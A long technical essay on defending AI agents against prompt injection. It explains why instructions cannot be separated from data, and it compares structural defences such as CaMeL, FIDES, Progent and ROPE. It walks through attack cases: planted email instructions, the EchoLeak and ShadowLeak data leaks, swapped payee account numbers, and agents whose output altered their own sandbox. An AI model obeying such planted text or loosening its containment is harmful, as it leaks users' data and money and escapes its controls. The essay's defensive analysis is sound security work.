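Willison's advice, taken strictly, rules out much of what people want agents for, including paying bills and sending email. A developer who builds such an agent anyway can assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and have ordinary software check what the model produces before anything acts on it. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. The model reads text that an attacker may have written.
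2. That text can influence anything the model produces afterwards.
3. No known method rules this influence out.
4. Whatever receives the output therefore has to treat it as if the attacker could have written it.

The first step is true of any agent that reads the web, email or public code. The second follows from how these models work. Attention computes the numbers behind each new token as a weighted sum over the text the model has read. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum into two parts:

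h_c = Σ α_cj W h_j (over trusted positions j) + Σ α_cj W h_j (over untrusted positions j)

Here c is a position that affects a decision, such as which tool to call, h_j is the model's representation of the token at position j, W is a matrix learned in training, and α_cj is the weight that position c gives to position j. The untrusted part vanishes only if all its weights are zero. The standard formula never gives a weight of exactly zero unless the developer blocks that position, and an agent cannot summarise an email whose positions are blocked.

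The untrusted part may still be too small to change the decision, and training is meant to make it that small. The argument therefore depends on the third step.

### Why a language model has no parameterised query

Parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, show how a system can keep input from being treated as a command. When a shop's website uses one to look up orders by customer name, it first sends the database the command with a blank for the name. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the name, so it only compares whatever the visitor typed with the names on file.

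*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the fix doesn't require anyone to recognise a hostile name, and adds that natural language has no grammar that would allow the same separation of instructions from data. A chat template labels each part of the input, but the model is only trained to follow those labels and can fail to, whereas a database always enforces the separation.

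A second difference is that a database can look up a name without understanding it, but an agent reads an email to decide what to write or do next. Even a perfect label marking the email as data would not specify how much the email should affect the result.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix. In the article's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. A database treats commands and data differently, but in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

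David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Attackers broke into many websites before developers widely adopted the fix for SQL injection, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their applications.

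Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside models of the present kind. One part concerns telling trusted from untrusted text by the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier errs at the rate

P = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the two sets of representations separate, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.99, the best classifier is still wrong in 1 of 200 cases. The sets certainly overlap at the model's input, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume that they overlap but do not prove it, although Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that they do.

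Another part of the proof requires that decisions such as whether to call a tool stay the same when someone merely re-encodes the untrusted text. Nobody can guarantee this property, because a text can be encoded in infinitely many ways and training can cover only some of them. But the property is different from resistance to injection, since an agent that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would also have it. The proof therefore better supports the claim that no amount of training can provide a guarantee than the claim that every model will fail.

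The third step depends only on the weaker claim, which OpenAI accepted in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

Pant and colleagues' proof does not apply to systems that enforce a separation by design. A developer could build a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or one that keeps untrusted text out of the computations that control its actions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use an outside program to allow or block its tool calls. The attacker's text can then still change the tool calls, but not the rule that the program applies to them.

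### When another program interprets the output

Many programs act on a model's output. A browser may run a script in it, and a database may execute it as a command. An attacker who influences the output can therefore use old attacks on websites, with the model writing the hostile input. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes several such cases. The table lists common destinations for model output and the controls for each, most of which web developers have used for years.

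| Destination | What hostile output could do | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Run a script, or contact an outside server | Encode the text so that the browser only displays it; restrict which servers it may contact |
| Database | Read, change or delete records | Let the model supply only values, and pass them as parameters |
| Shell (a program that runs typed commands) | Run any command on the computer | Offer a narrow function instead, or isolate the shell |
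| File system | Reach files outside the intended folder | Check the final location before opening the file |

Encoding replaces characters that have a special meaning with harmless equivalents, and the right replacements depend on where the text will be used. Text made safe for a web page may still be dangerous in a database command.

Parameterised queries can protect the database even though they can't protect the model. If the model only extracts a customer's name from an email, the database can treat that name as a value, no matter who influenced it. Parameterised queries don't give this protection when the model writes the whole command, as it does in products that let people query a database in plain English. OWASP gives the example of a request that leads the model to write a command deleting every table. The command is valid, so checking its syntax won't stop it, but a read-only database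 account would.

Coding agents have the same problem, since their job is to write and run programs. No filter can reliably separate harmful code from useful code, so the developer has to run the code in an isolated environment that contains no passwords and has no unnecessary network access.

### Authorising a tool call

OWASP advises developers to treat the model as "any other user", but this can give an agent too much access. An employee is allowed to send files from their own mailbox, so a program that treats the agent as that employee will let it send them too. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, it is safer for the program to check whether the stranger should be able to cause the action.

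When a model's output is treated as untrusted, a tool call is a request that ordinary software may grant or refuse. The software has to check whether the user is allowed to take the requested action and where the call's arguments came from. The first check stops an employee from using a company's agent to read everyone's salary. The second is necessary when an attacker tries to use permissions that the user does have.

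Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. One message, from a stranger, contains a planted instruction, and the model proposes a tool call that would send the company's salary file to an outside address given in the message. The user works in payroll and is allowed to open the file. The table shows what happens to the call if the assistant has full access to the mailbox and the files.

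| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the call well formed, with a valid address and an existing file? | Passes |
| May this user open the file and send email? | Passes |
| Does summarising email require sending anything? | No, so the software stops the call |
| Did the address come from the user or the user's contacts? | No, so this would also stop it |
| May this file go to an outside address? | Stops the call if the company has marked the file as internal |
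| Does the user approve? | Depends on what the user sees and reads |

The check against the user's task is the first to stop the call. It is easy to apply if the user pressed a "summarise" button, because the developer can decide in advance that summarising never requires sending anything. If the user typed the request, the system has to work out which actions the request permits before the agent reads any email, because the stranger's text could influence a later decision.

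Which check matters depends on the user's request. If the user had asked the assistant to summarise the mail and answer anyone waiting for a reply, sending email would be part of the task, and the stranger's address would be acceptable because a reply goes to whoever wrote the message. A rule against attaching files to automatic replies would still stop the model from attaching the salary file, but the model could copy the figures into the text of the reply. Only the fifth check, extended to anything the model writes after reading the file, would reliably prevent that.

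If a user asked the agent to do whatever the messages require, the software would have almost nothing to compare the tool call with. OpenAI advises users against such broad instructions, according to The Decoder.

The developer could also have prevented the attack before any of these checks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* discusses almost the same case, an assistant that summarises email through a plug-in that can also send it. It suggests a plug-in that can only read mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must review and send every message. Either of the first two would make the proposed call fail.

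### EchoLeak

Removing an AI assistant's ability to send email does not prevent every data leak. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's email and company documents, could not send email on its own, but it was vulnerable to an attack that leaked data. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, called EchoLeak and registered as CVE-2025-32711, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that customers did not have to do anything.

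The attacker sent the victim an email, which the victim did not need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. Its answer then caused the victim's software to automatically send an outside server a request that carried private data to the attacker.

Software that checked only Copilot's tool calls could have missed the leak, because the data left when another program displayed the answer. Microsoft had controls on that display step and a classifier that screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers got past all of them. A simpler rule that blocks all contact with outside servers when an answer is displayed would leave fewer gaps, although answers could no longer include pictures from other sites.

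Reddy and Gujral also see a failure of least privilege, because Copilot combined a stranger's email with internal material in one request. They report that Microsoft's patches added options to exclude outside messages from some requests. This restores a boundary, but Copilot then can't use the excluded messages even when they contain the answer.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the public record at GCVE (2025), the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the component containing the flaw and could slightly alter data as well as disclose it, and the US database did not. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal data from a production system. However, the theft was a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft reported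 no known use of the flaw against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

That paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. An email could make the research agent send data from the user's Gmail account to an attacker's website. The request came from the service's computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have detected it. A company that uses such a service therefore has to rely on the provider to check what data the agent sends out.

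### Is this the main structural defence?

OWASP's lists divide the principle between two categories. Improper output handling covers software that passes on a model's output without checking it enough. Excessive agency covers systems that can do too much when the output is wrong, whether because of an attack or an ordinary mistake. EchoLeak's last step falls mainly under improper output handling, and the salary file example under excessive agency, because the tool call in that example was well formed.

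Output handling has fallen in OWASP's rankings while excessive agency has risen. In the 2023 list, which Reddy and Gujral use to classify EchoLeak, output handling was second and excessive agency eighth. In the 2025 list they were fifth and sixth. OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document, reports output handling as tenth and excessive agency as third, and SC Media gives the same order. In OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says excessive agency is "now number three".

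Distrusting output may still be the main structural defence, even though the output category fell from fifth to tenth. The ranks are relative, and Invicti says the category fell because others became more urgent. Invicti also notes that the category became broader in 2026. It now includes programs that automatically load outside content mentioned in an answer, as in EchoLeak.

The list's scoring method is also a poor test of any defence. A vote among practitioners made up three quarters of each score. The rest came from public records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. Victims may also fail to notice an injection, or record only its result. The public record of EchoLeak is titled "Information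 Disclosure", and Reddy and Gujral link the attack's steps to five OWASP categories, so someone counting incidents could reasonably classify it in several ways.

Measuring how well a defence works takes tests with and without it, which a ranking of problems doesn't provide. But the salary-file example does show that the claim is wrong if "distrusting output" means only validation and encoding. Validation and encoding are essential when output goes to a browser or database, but they would let through a correctly written request to send a file to a thief. For an agent with tools, authorisation and limited privileges matter more.

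The claim is more convincing if it means that no model output can authorise an action on its own. Validation, authorisation and isolation all apply this idea, and OWASP's 2026 guidance on prompt injection combines them. Under that guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, developers should assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and should limit what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. The aim, in a line Invicti quotes, is that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model.

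Even in this broad sense, the principle leaves most of the work to the developer, who must still decide which calls a task permits and where a file may go. A program that strictly enforces a careless policy can still approve an attacker's request. The principle also offers little protection when the output goes only to a person. If an injection makes the assistant omit an urgent message from its summary, the summary is harmless to every program that handles it, but the user has no reason to look for the missing message.

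### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. OWASP describes several common ways agents end up with more than they need. For example, a developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a plug-in that can also delete them. A plug-in from an abandoned trial remains available to the agent. A tool meant to open one user's files logs in with an account that can open everyone's.

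These mistakes are easy to fix, and the fixes don't depend on anyone recognising an attack. An agent that recommends products can use a database account that can only read the product table. If the agent needs to save a file, the developer can give it a function that only writes files instead of a shell, which can also run other commands.

A general assistant is harder to limit because its users want it to do many different jobs, such as reading mail, paying invoices and booking flights. Even the least access that covers all of them is very broad. The developer can instead grant access for one task at a time. David C recommends the strict rule that would have stopped the ServiceNow attack, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

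Limits can also apply to amounts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software caps each refund whatever the worker believes. The comparison is useful for design, but it understates the danger because an attacker can often practise on thousands of copies of the same agent, which a fraudster can't do with a human worker. A low cap on each refund is therefore of limited use unless the total is capped too.

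Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security who contributes to OWASP's work, has warned that familiar restrictions can fail when applied to agents. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports two of Fogel's examples. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of the isolated environment meant to contain it. These examples are reasons to check what each command would do and to keep the restrictions where the agent can't change them, not to give agents more access.

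Fogel also described Meta's Rule of Two as a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, because researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the dangerous properties. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can change files may delete something valuable even without access to private data.

### The limits of human approval

When a task needs a dangerous tool, OWASP recommends that a person approve each high-impact action. Approval can catch a call that the written policy did not account for, but only if the person notices that something is wrong.

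If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile, the user will approve about 10,000 harmless requests over 500 days, on average, before the first hostile one arrives. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Asking less often would probably help more than adding warnings to the dialog.

ChatGPT has a mechanism of this kind, called Safe Url, designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. When it detects this, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so users should seldom be asked to confirm.

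The principle of distrusting a model's output also applies to the approval dialog. If the model writes the explanation of a proposed action, an attacker may have influenced the explanation as well as the action. Ordinary software should therefore build the dialog directly from the tool call. Even then, the user may not know whether an account number belongs to the plumber.

Approval works best when the user already expects to review the action. Someone who asks for a draft letter expects to read it before sending it, and will probably notice a paragraph of salary figures. But a user who asks an agent to clear 200 messages overnight wants to avoid reading them, and will be asleep when the agent requests approval. For that kind of task, the developer has to decide beforehand what the agent may do alone, and hold everything else until the user can review it in the morning.

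## How can a system keep untrusted text from steering its actions?

A developer who distrusts a model's output still needs a way to decide which tool calls to carry out. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several structural defences. In some, the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text, while in others it reads everything and separate software checks each call. The request "Pay the bill in this file" illustrates the differences.

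Suppose the file is a plumber's invoice that reached the user by email. The request settles only part of the payment:

| Part of the action | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Making a payment | The user's request |
| Which file to read | The user's request |
| The payee's account number | The file |
| The amount | The file |
| The payment reference | The file |

An attacker who can edit the file could add an instruction, such as one to email the user's bank statements to a stranger. They could also replace the plumber's account number with their own, without adding any instruction. Most of the designs below handle the added instruction well. The changed number is harder to defend against, because the agent needs an account number and the file is the only source the user mentioned.

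### Two models, only one with tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model can use tools and receives only trusted input, chiefly the user's request. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he called the controller, passes material between them and carries out the actions. With the bill, the work would go like this:

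1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks it to open the file.
2. The controller opens the file, stores the text under a name such as $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for the account number and the amount in $VAR1. The controller has the quarantined model find them, and stores the answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
4. The privileged model requests a payment of $VAR3 to $VAR2. The controller fills in the real values and makes the payment.

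No text in the file can make the privileged model choose a different tool, because that model never reads the file. An instruction to email the bank statements reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

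The pattern does not protect the account number. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then follows exactly the steps the user wanted, but the document goes to the attacker. In the same way, the controller would pay whatever account number it had stored as $VAR2.

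Willison had other reservations from the start and called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets the file's text reach the privileged model. The user also still sees the quarantined model's output, which might persuade them to copy private data into a hostile website.

### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone reads the file

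The DeepMind paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also records where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. The same steps apply to the bill.

The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted version of the programming language Python. It has seen only the request, so the program refers to the bill without containing any of its text:

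```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number in [bill]")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due in [bill]")
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

CaMeL then runs the program with a custom interpreter that tracks where each value came from. The interpreter tags the contents of `bill` as coming from a source that outsiders can write to. Since `account` and `amount` derive from `bill`, their tags record that origin too.

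CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They record a value's source and who may read it, and a policy takes this information into account. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, the tags don't grant permission themselves.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant may always fetch the last email, but it may send messages without asking only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user to approve the message. A bank could apply the same rule to payees. The payment would go through if the account number matched one the user had saved for the plumber. If the number appeared only in the file, the software would ask the user to approve the payment, and the user would have to find out whose account it was.

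CaMeL therefore prevents text in the file from adding a tool call to the program, and prevents a value taken from the file from reaching a tool if the policy forbids it. But the file can still supply a false value that the policy allows. For example, if the policy covers only payees, an attacker could leave the plumber's saved account number unchanged and multiply the amount by ten.

Writing the program first also makes it hard to handle a request whose steps depend on what the file says. If the bill offers a choice between one payment and two instalments, a program written without seeing it may have no line for the second payment. With a request like "Do what this email asks", the privileged model has almost nothing to plan from.

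Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL researchers list this burden among the system's limitations and do not consider prompt injection solved. Willison liked the design because it relies on established security engineering instead of adding another model to detect attacks. But he was nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds hard himself after two decades of working on application security.

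The separation also helps privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never receives the contents of the bill, and the quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer might be able to do it.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL fixes its program in advance, whereas an ordinary agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES, a Microsoft system, chooses each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of Willison's two-model pattern.

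Labelling data to control where it may go, as in the earlier example of the bank statements, is called information-flow control. Computer scientists developed it decades before language models. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest version each label has two levels, which gives four combinations:

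| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request | The user's account balance |
| Untrusted | A public web page | The plumber's bill |

When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive level of each label. Text based on the account balance and a public web page is therefore both secret and untrusted. Confidentiality labels can also list the permitted readers. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

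FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model has read, because the output may draw on any of it. This rule would be very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because once the agent had read the bill, every later tool call would count as untrusted.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data only when necessary. When a tool returns data, the software compares each part's label with the conversation's current label. If adding a part would make that label more restrictive, the software stores the part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. With an email, the model might see the date, which the mail system sets, but not the body. Willison's original pattern would have hidden both from the privileged model.

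To pay the bill, the main model uses an isolated model to extract the account number and amount into new variables, then requests a payment using the variables' names. The main model has still read only trusted text, so the decision to make a payment is trusted, but the account number and amount are not. The policy determines how the system handles the request.

Costa and colleagues give a strict rule for actions with consequences:

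label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = trusted

The symbol ⊔ combines labels, so a single untrusted argument blocks the call. FIDES therefore blocks the bill payment, whether or not anyone has tampered with the bill. The FIDES tests on AgentDojo, however, used a looser rule for payments that checks only the label of the call, not those of its arguments. Under that rule, the payment would go through, and if an attacker had changed the account number, the attacker would receive the money.

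The mechanism works correctly whether the agent refuses to pay bills from files or accepts the account numbers in them. Labels can't determine which policy is right, so someone still has to decide what the agent should do.

A separate rule, similar to the one from Siu and colleagues, protects confidential data by allowing a transfer only if every recipient is authorised to read the data. A stranger is not authorised to read the user's bank statements, so the rule blocks the email even if an injection has taken over the main model. Costa and colleagues note that the rule limits the effects of an injection but does not prevent it.

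Sometimes the main model needs a fact from the untrusted text, such as whether the bill is due this week. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and record that type in the answer's label. A policy may then let the main model act on the answer, because a yes or no cannot contain a hidden instruction, though the attacker can still make the answer wrong. If the main model opens the full text instead, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks the payment tool from then on.

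Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secret data to a place where an unauthorised person can read it. The property does not cover what people can infer from the agent's choices. If a user tells the agent to pay the plumber only when the account holds more than £5,000, the payment reveals something about the balance. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

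### Progent: permissions for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything but restricts the tool calls it can make. A policy is a list of rules, each specifying a tool and conditions on its arguments. The software blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try another way to do the user's task.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. An attacker might influence these proposals, because the model now sees tool results. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, the software applies the new policy automatically only if

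A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the two policies. It works on the rules themselves, so clever wording in an email cannot affect its result. Expanding the agent's permissions requires approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. Without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

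In the main example for Progent, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval to use more tools. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the software automatically restricts Slack messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. To send email, the agent would need its permissions expanded again, which the approver can refuse. Progent can therefore support a request for which CaMeL's planner could write very little of the plan, as long as the approver can tell a necessary expansion from a hostile one.

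For the bill, the first policy might allow the agent to read the named file and pay any account, since nobody has seen the account number yet. The agent can't email the bank statements to anyone because no rule allows email. After the agent reads the file, the model may propose restricting payments to the account number it found. Because this change narrows the policy, the software applies it without anyone's approval. If the attacker wrote the number, the agent can now pay only the attacker's account.

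Monotonic confinement still holds in that case, because it guarantees only that permissions do not grow. Shi and colleagues say that attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs are outside Progent's scope. A more cautious initial policy could leave out the payment tool. The agent would then need approval to pay, and someone would have to decide whether the account number was right.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead to an update that loosens the policy. The solver identifies every update that does so, but this helps only if the approver sometimes refuses. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept all such updates, to represent a careless user.

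Progent also supports fixed rules that apply to every task and override the model's policy. A company could use one to allow payments only to approved accounts, as with ScopeGate. This would block a payment to a changed account number whatever the file contained, but new suppliers would pose the same difficulty.

### The Rule of Two: limiting a whole session

The designs described so far require special software around the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that a developer can apply by listing what an agent reads and what it can do. Under the rule, a single session should not combine all three of these properties: untrusted input, access to a sensitive system and the ability to change something. Paying the bill involves all three, because the file is untrusted input, the bank account is a sensitive system and the payment is a change.

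Meta's own example is an email assistant, and it describes a way to remove each property. The first two options below adapt its suggestions to the bill:

- Let the agent read only bills from senders the user trusts.
- Let it pay only trusted payees, or pay only after a person has checked the details.
- Give it no access to the real bank account, which makes the agent safe but unable to do the job.

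If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work on its own. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them. A new session, in which the model starts without the earlier text, can have a different combination of properties. An agent may also change its combination during a session if the change is irreversible. For example, it could research something on the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

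The rule does not treat the account number specially. Under it, a person reviews the payment, but Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it. The developer also has to classify each tool correctly. The website preview tool in the VS Code flaw described earlier could also send data out, so a developer who listed it as harmless would have misapplied the rule.

### ROPE: checking where an argument came from

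*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read untrusted text and choose its steps freely, but checks the origin of each sensitive argument. Before the system goes into use, its developers list every tool that can change something or send data out, mark the arguments an attacker could use to do harm, and give each a default rule. For a payment, the marked argument is the recipient.

When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads the request and some trusted facts about the user's account. It can replace a default rule with one that suits the task better. The main rules, applied to the payee's account number, are:

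| Rule | Account numbers the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Those in the user's request |
| Sourced (the default) | Those in the request, or in content from an authenticated sender the user named |
| Record | Those in the request, or in the user's own records, such as past payments |
| Constant | One fixed number that the router took from the request |
| Free | Any number |

While the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything it reads. The software relies on evidence that the author of a text cannot fake in the text itself, such as a sender address that the mail system has verified. Before a payment, it checks whether the proposed account number appears in one of the accepted sources. The whole number must match, so finding the same digits inside a longer number is not enough.

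By default, ROPE treats a number found only in a file as untrusted, even if the user named the file, because anyone might have written in it. Ma and colleagues report a test with no attacker in which a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The agent proposed the right payment, but the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, so ROPE blocked the call and the bill stayed unpaid.

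The request would succeed if the user typed the account number, or if the user named the plumber's email address as a source and the number was in the text of a verified message. If the user had paid the plumber before, the router could choose the "record" rule and the software could match the number against the earlier payment.

The router can also choose "free", which is meant for values that the user lets a document or web page supply. The payment then goes through with any account number, including an attacker's. A developer can prevent this by ignoring every change that would loosen a default rule, but this also blocks more legitimate payments.

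Ma and colleagues prove two properties for tool-call arguments whose rule names accepted sources. A value that appears only in text an attacker could have written never reaches such an argument, and rewording an injection cannot change the software's decision about a given value. An automated search can therefore try thousands of phrasings without getting a particular account number accepted, although the phrasing may still affect which calls the agent attempts.

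The first property concerns where a value appears, not whether it is the right value for the task. If the user's records contain both the plumber's account and the landlord's, an injection might make the agent pay the landlord instead of the plumber. Developers also have to choose the right arguments to protect. The published payment rules restrict the recipient but not the amount, so an attacker could inflate a bill from a known payee. A CaMeL policy that covers only recipients has the same weakness.

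The agent's own actions could also corrupt the records. If it once paid an attacker, the attacker's account number would enter the payment history, and a later check might accept it as the user's own data. To prevent this, the proof requires any value the agent writes into such a record to first pass a check at least as strict as any later check that relies on the record. A payment made under the "free" rule does not meet this requirement.

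### APEX: a contract that includes the file

*APEX*, from October 2026, also turns the user's request into fixed rules before the agent reads anything untrusted. Its contract lists the actions the user has authorised and how the software may determine each argument. For the bill, the contract could have three parts:

1. Obtain the contents of the named file.
2. Derive the payee's account number and the amount from those contents.
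3. Make a payment with those two values.

When the agent proposes an action, the software checks that the contract authorises that kind of action, then looks for evidence supporting each argument in a record of what every tool returned. This record can show that the bill contains a certain number, but it cannot authorise a new action. The software rejects an email to a stranger because the contract includes no email. It also rejects a payment to an account number from some other message, because the contract allows only the file as a source for that number.

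If several values in the file could be the payee's account number, a model has to choose one. It can choose only from values that the software took from the permitted source, but it may choose the wrong one.

A second mechanism is meant to catch actions that look legitimate but use information in a way the user did not authorise. The software replaces parts of the untrusted text that the task does not need with unique decoy values. For example, it might replace an account number in an unrelated message that the agent reads while looking for the bill. If a decoy appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information the task did not need, and the software blocks the action. The software cannot protect the payee's number in the bill itself this way, because the task requires that number.

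After blocking an action, *APEX* can correct it using values it has already verified, or hand the remaining work to a fresh agent that has not read the hostile text. The contract stays the same throughout, so *APEX* cannot fully handle a request whose required actions are not known in advance, such as the to-do list in Alice's email.

If a user asks an agent to "pay the bill in this file" and an attacker has replaced the only account number in the bill, *APEX* pays the attacker because it treats the request as permission to use that number. ROPE by default does not, so even genuine bills go unpaid until the user supplies the number in some other way. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request, but ROPE's seems the better default for a first payment to a new payee, since an unpaid bill is easier to fix than a payment to an attacker.

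### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee holds only if certain things outside the model are correct. The table lists these conditions and what happens when the file contains a false account number and the user has never paid the plumber before.

| Design | Result with a false account number | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model pattern | Pays the attacker | The controller never shows the file's text to the privileged model |
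| CaMeL, with a rule on payees | Asks the user | The policy and the record of where values came from |
| FIDES | Refuses under the strict rule, pays under the tested one | The labels and the choice of rule |
| Progent | Pays if the policy allows any account | The first policy and the approver's decisions |
| Rule of Two | Asks a person | The list of what each tool can do |
| ROPE | Refuses, unless the router chooses "free" | The origin data, the user's records and the list of sensitive arguments |
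| *APEX* | Pays the attacker | The contract and the record of tool results |

Designs that derive a plan or a policy from the user's request also assume that the request contains only what the user meant to say. An attacker who could change the request would control the defence along with the agent. This assumption is most likely to fail when the user pastes in text. If the user pastes the bill into the chat instead of naming the file, ROPE finds the account number in the request and accepts it as the user's own. Willison warned in 2023 that pasted text would defeat his two-model pattern.

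FIDES and ROPE also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantees do not cover the poisoned descriptions that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

A model that writes a policy can make mistakes even when there is no attack. Progent, ROPE and *APEX* use a model to interpret the request, and the software then enforces that interpretation even when it is wrong. Ma and colleagues compared several models as routers on 60 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two default rules, both on a task where the user had let outside content determine the value, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67. Keeping the defaults as a minimum limits the harm from a poor router, but someone still has to set the defaults correctly.

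Correct labels may be the hardest thing to supply in a real product. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. The developer of an office assistant has no such list and must work out who could have written each field in every connected service. Some services already have this information, since a mail system can verify a sender and a bank has records of which payments its customer made. But the agent's software must carry that information through to the tool-call check, and Ma and colleagues note that coverage is uneven.

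A developer could try to fill the gaps by relabelling a document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. A classifier would also be unlikely to detect a false account number, because it looks like any other.

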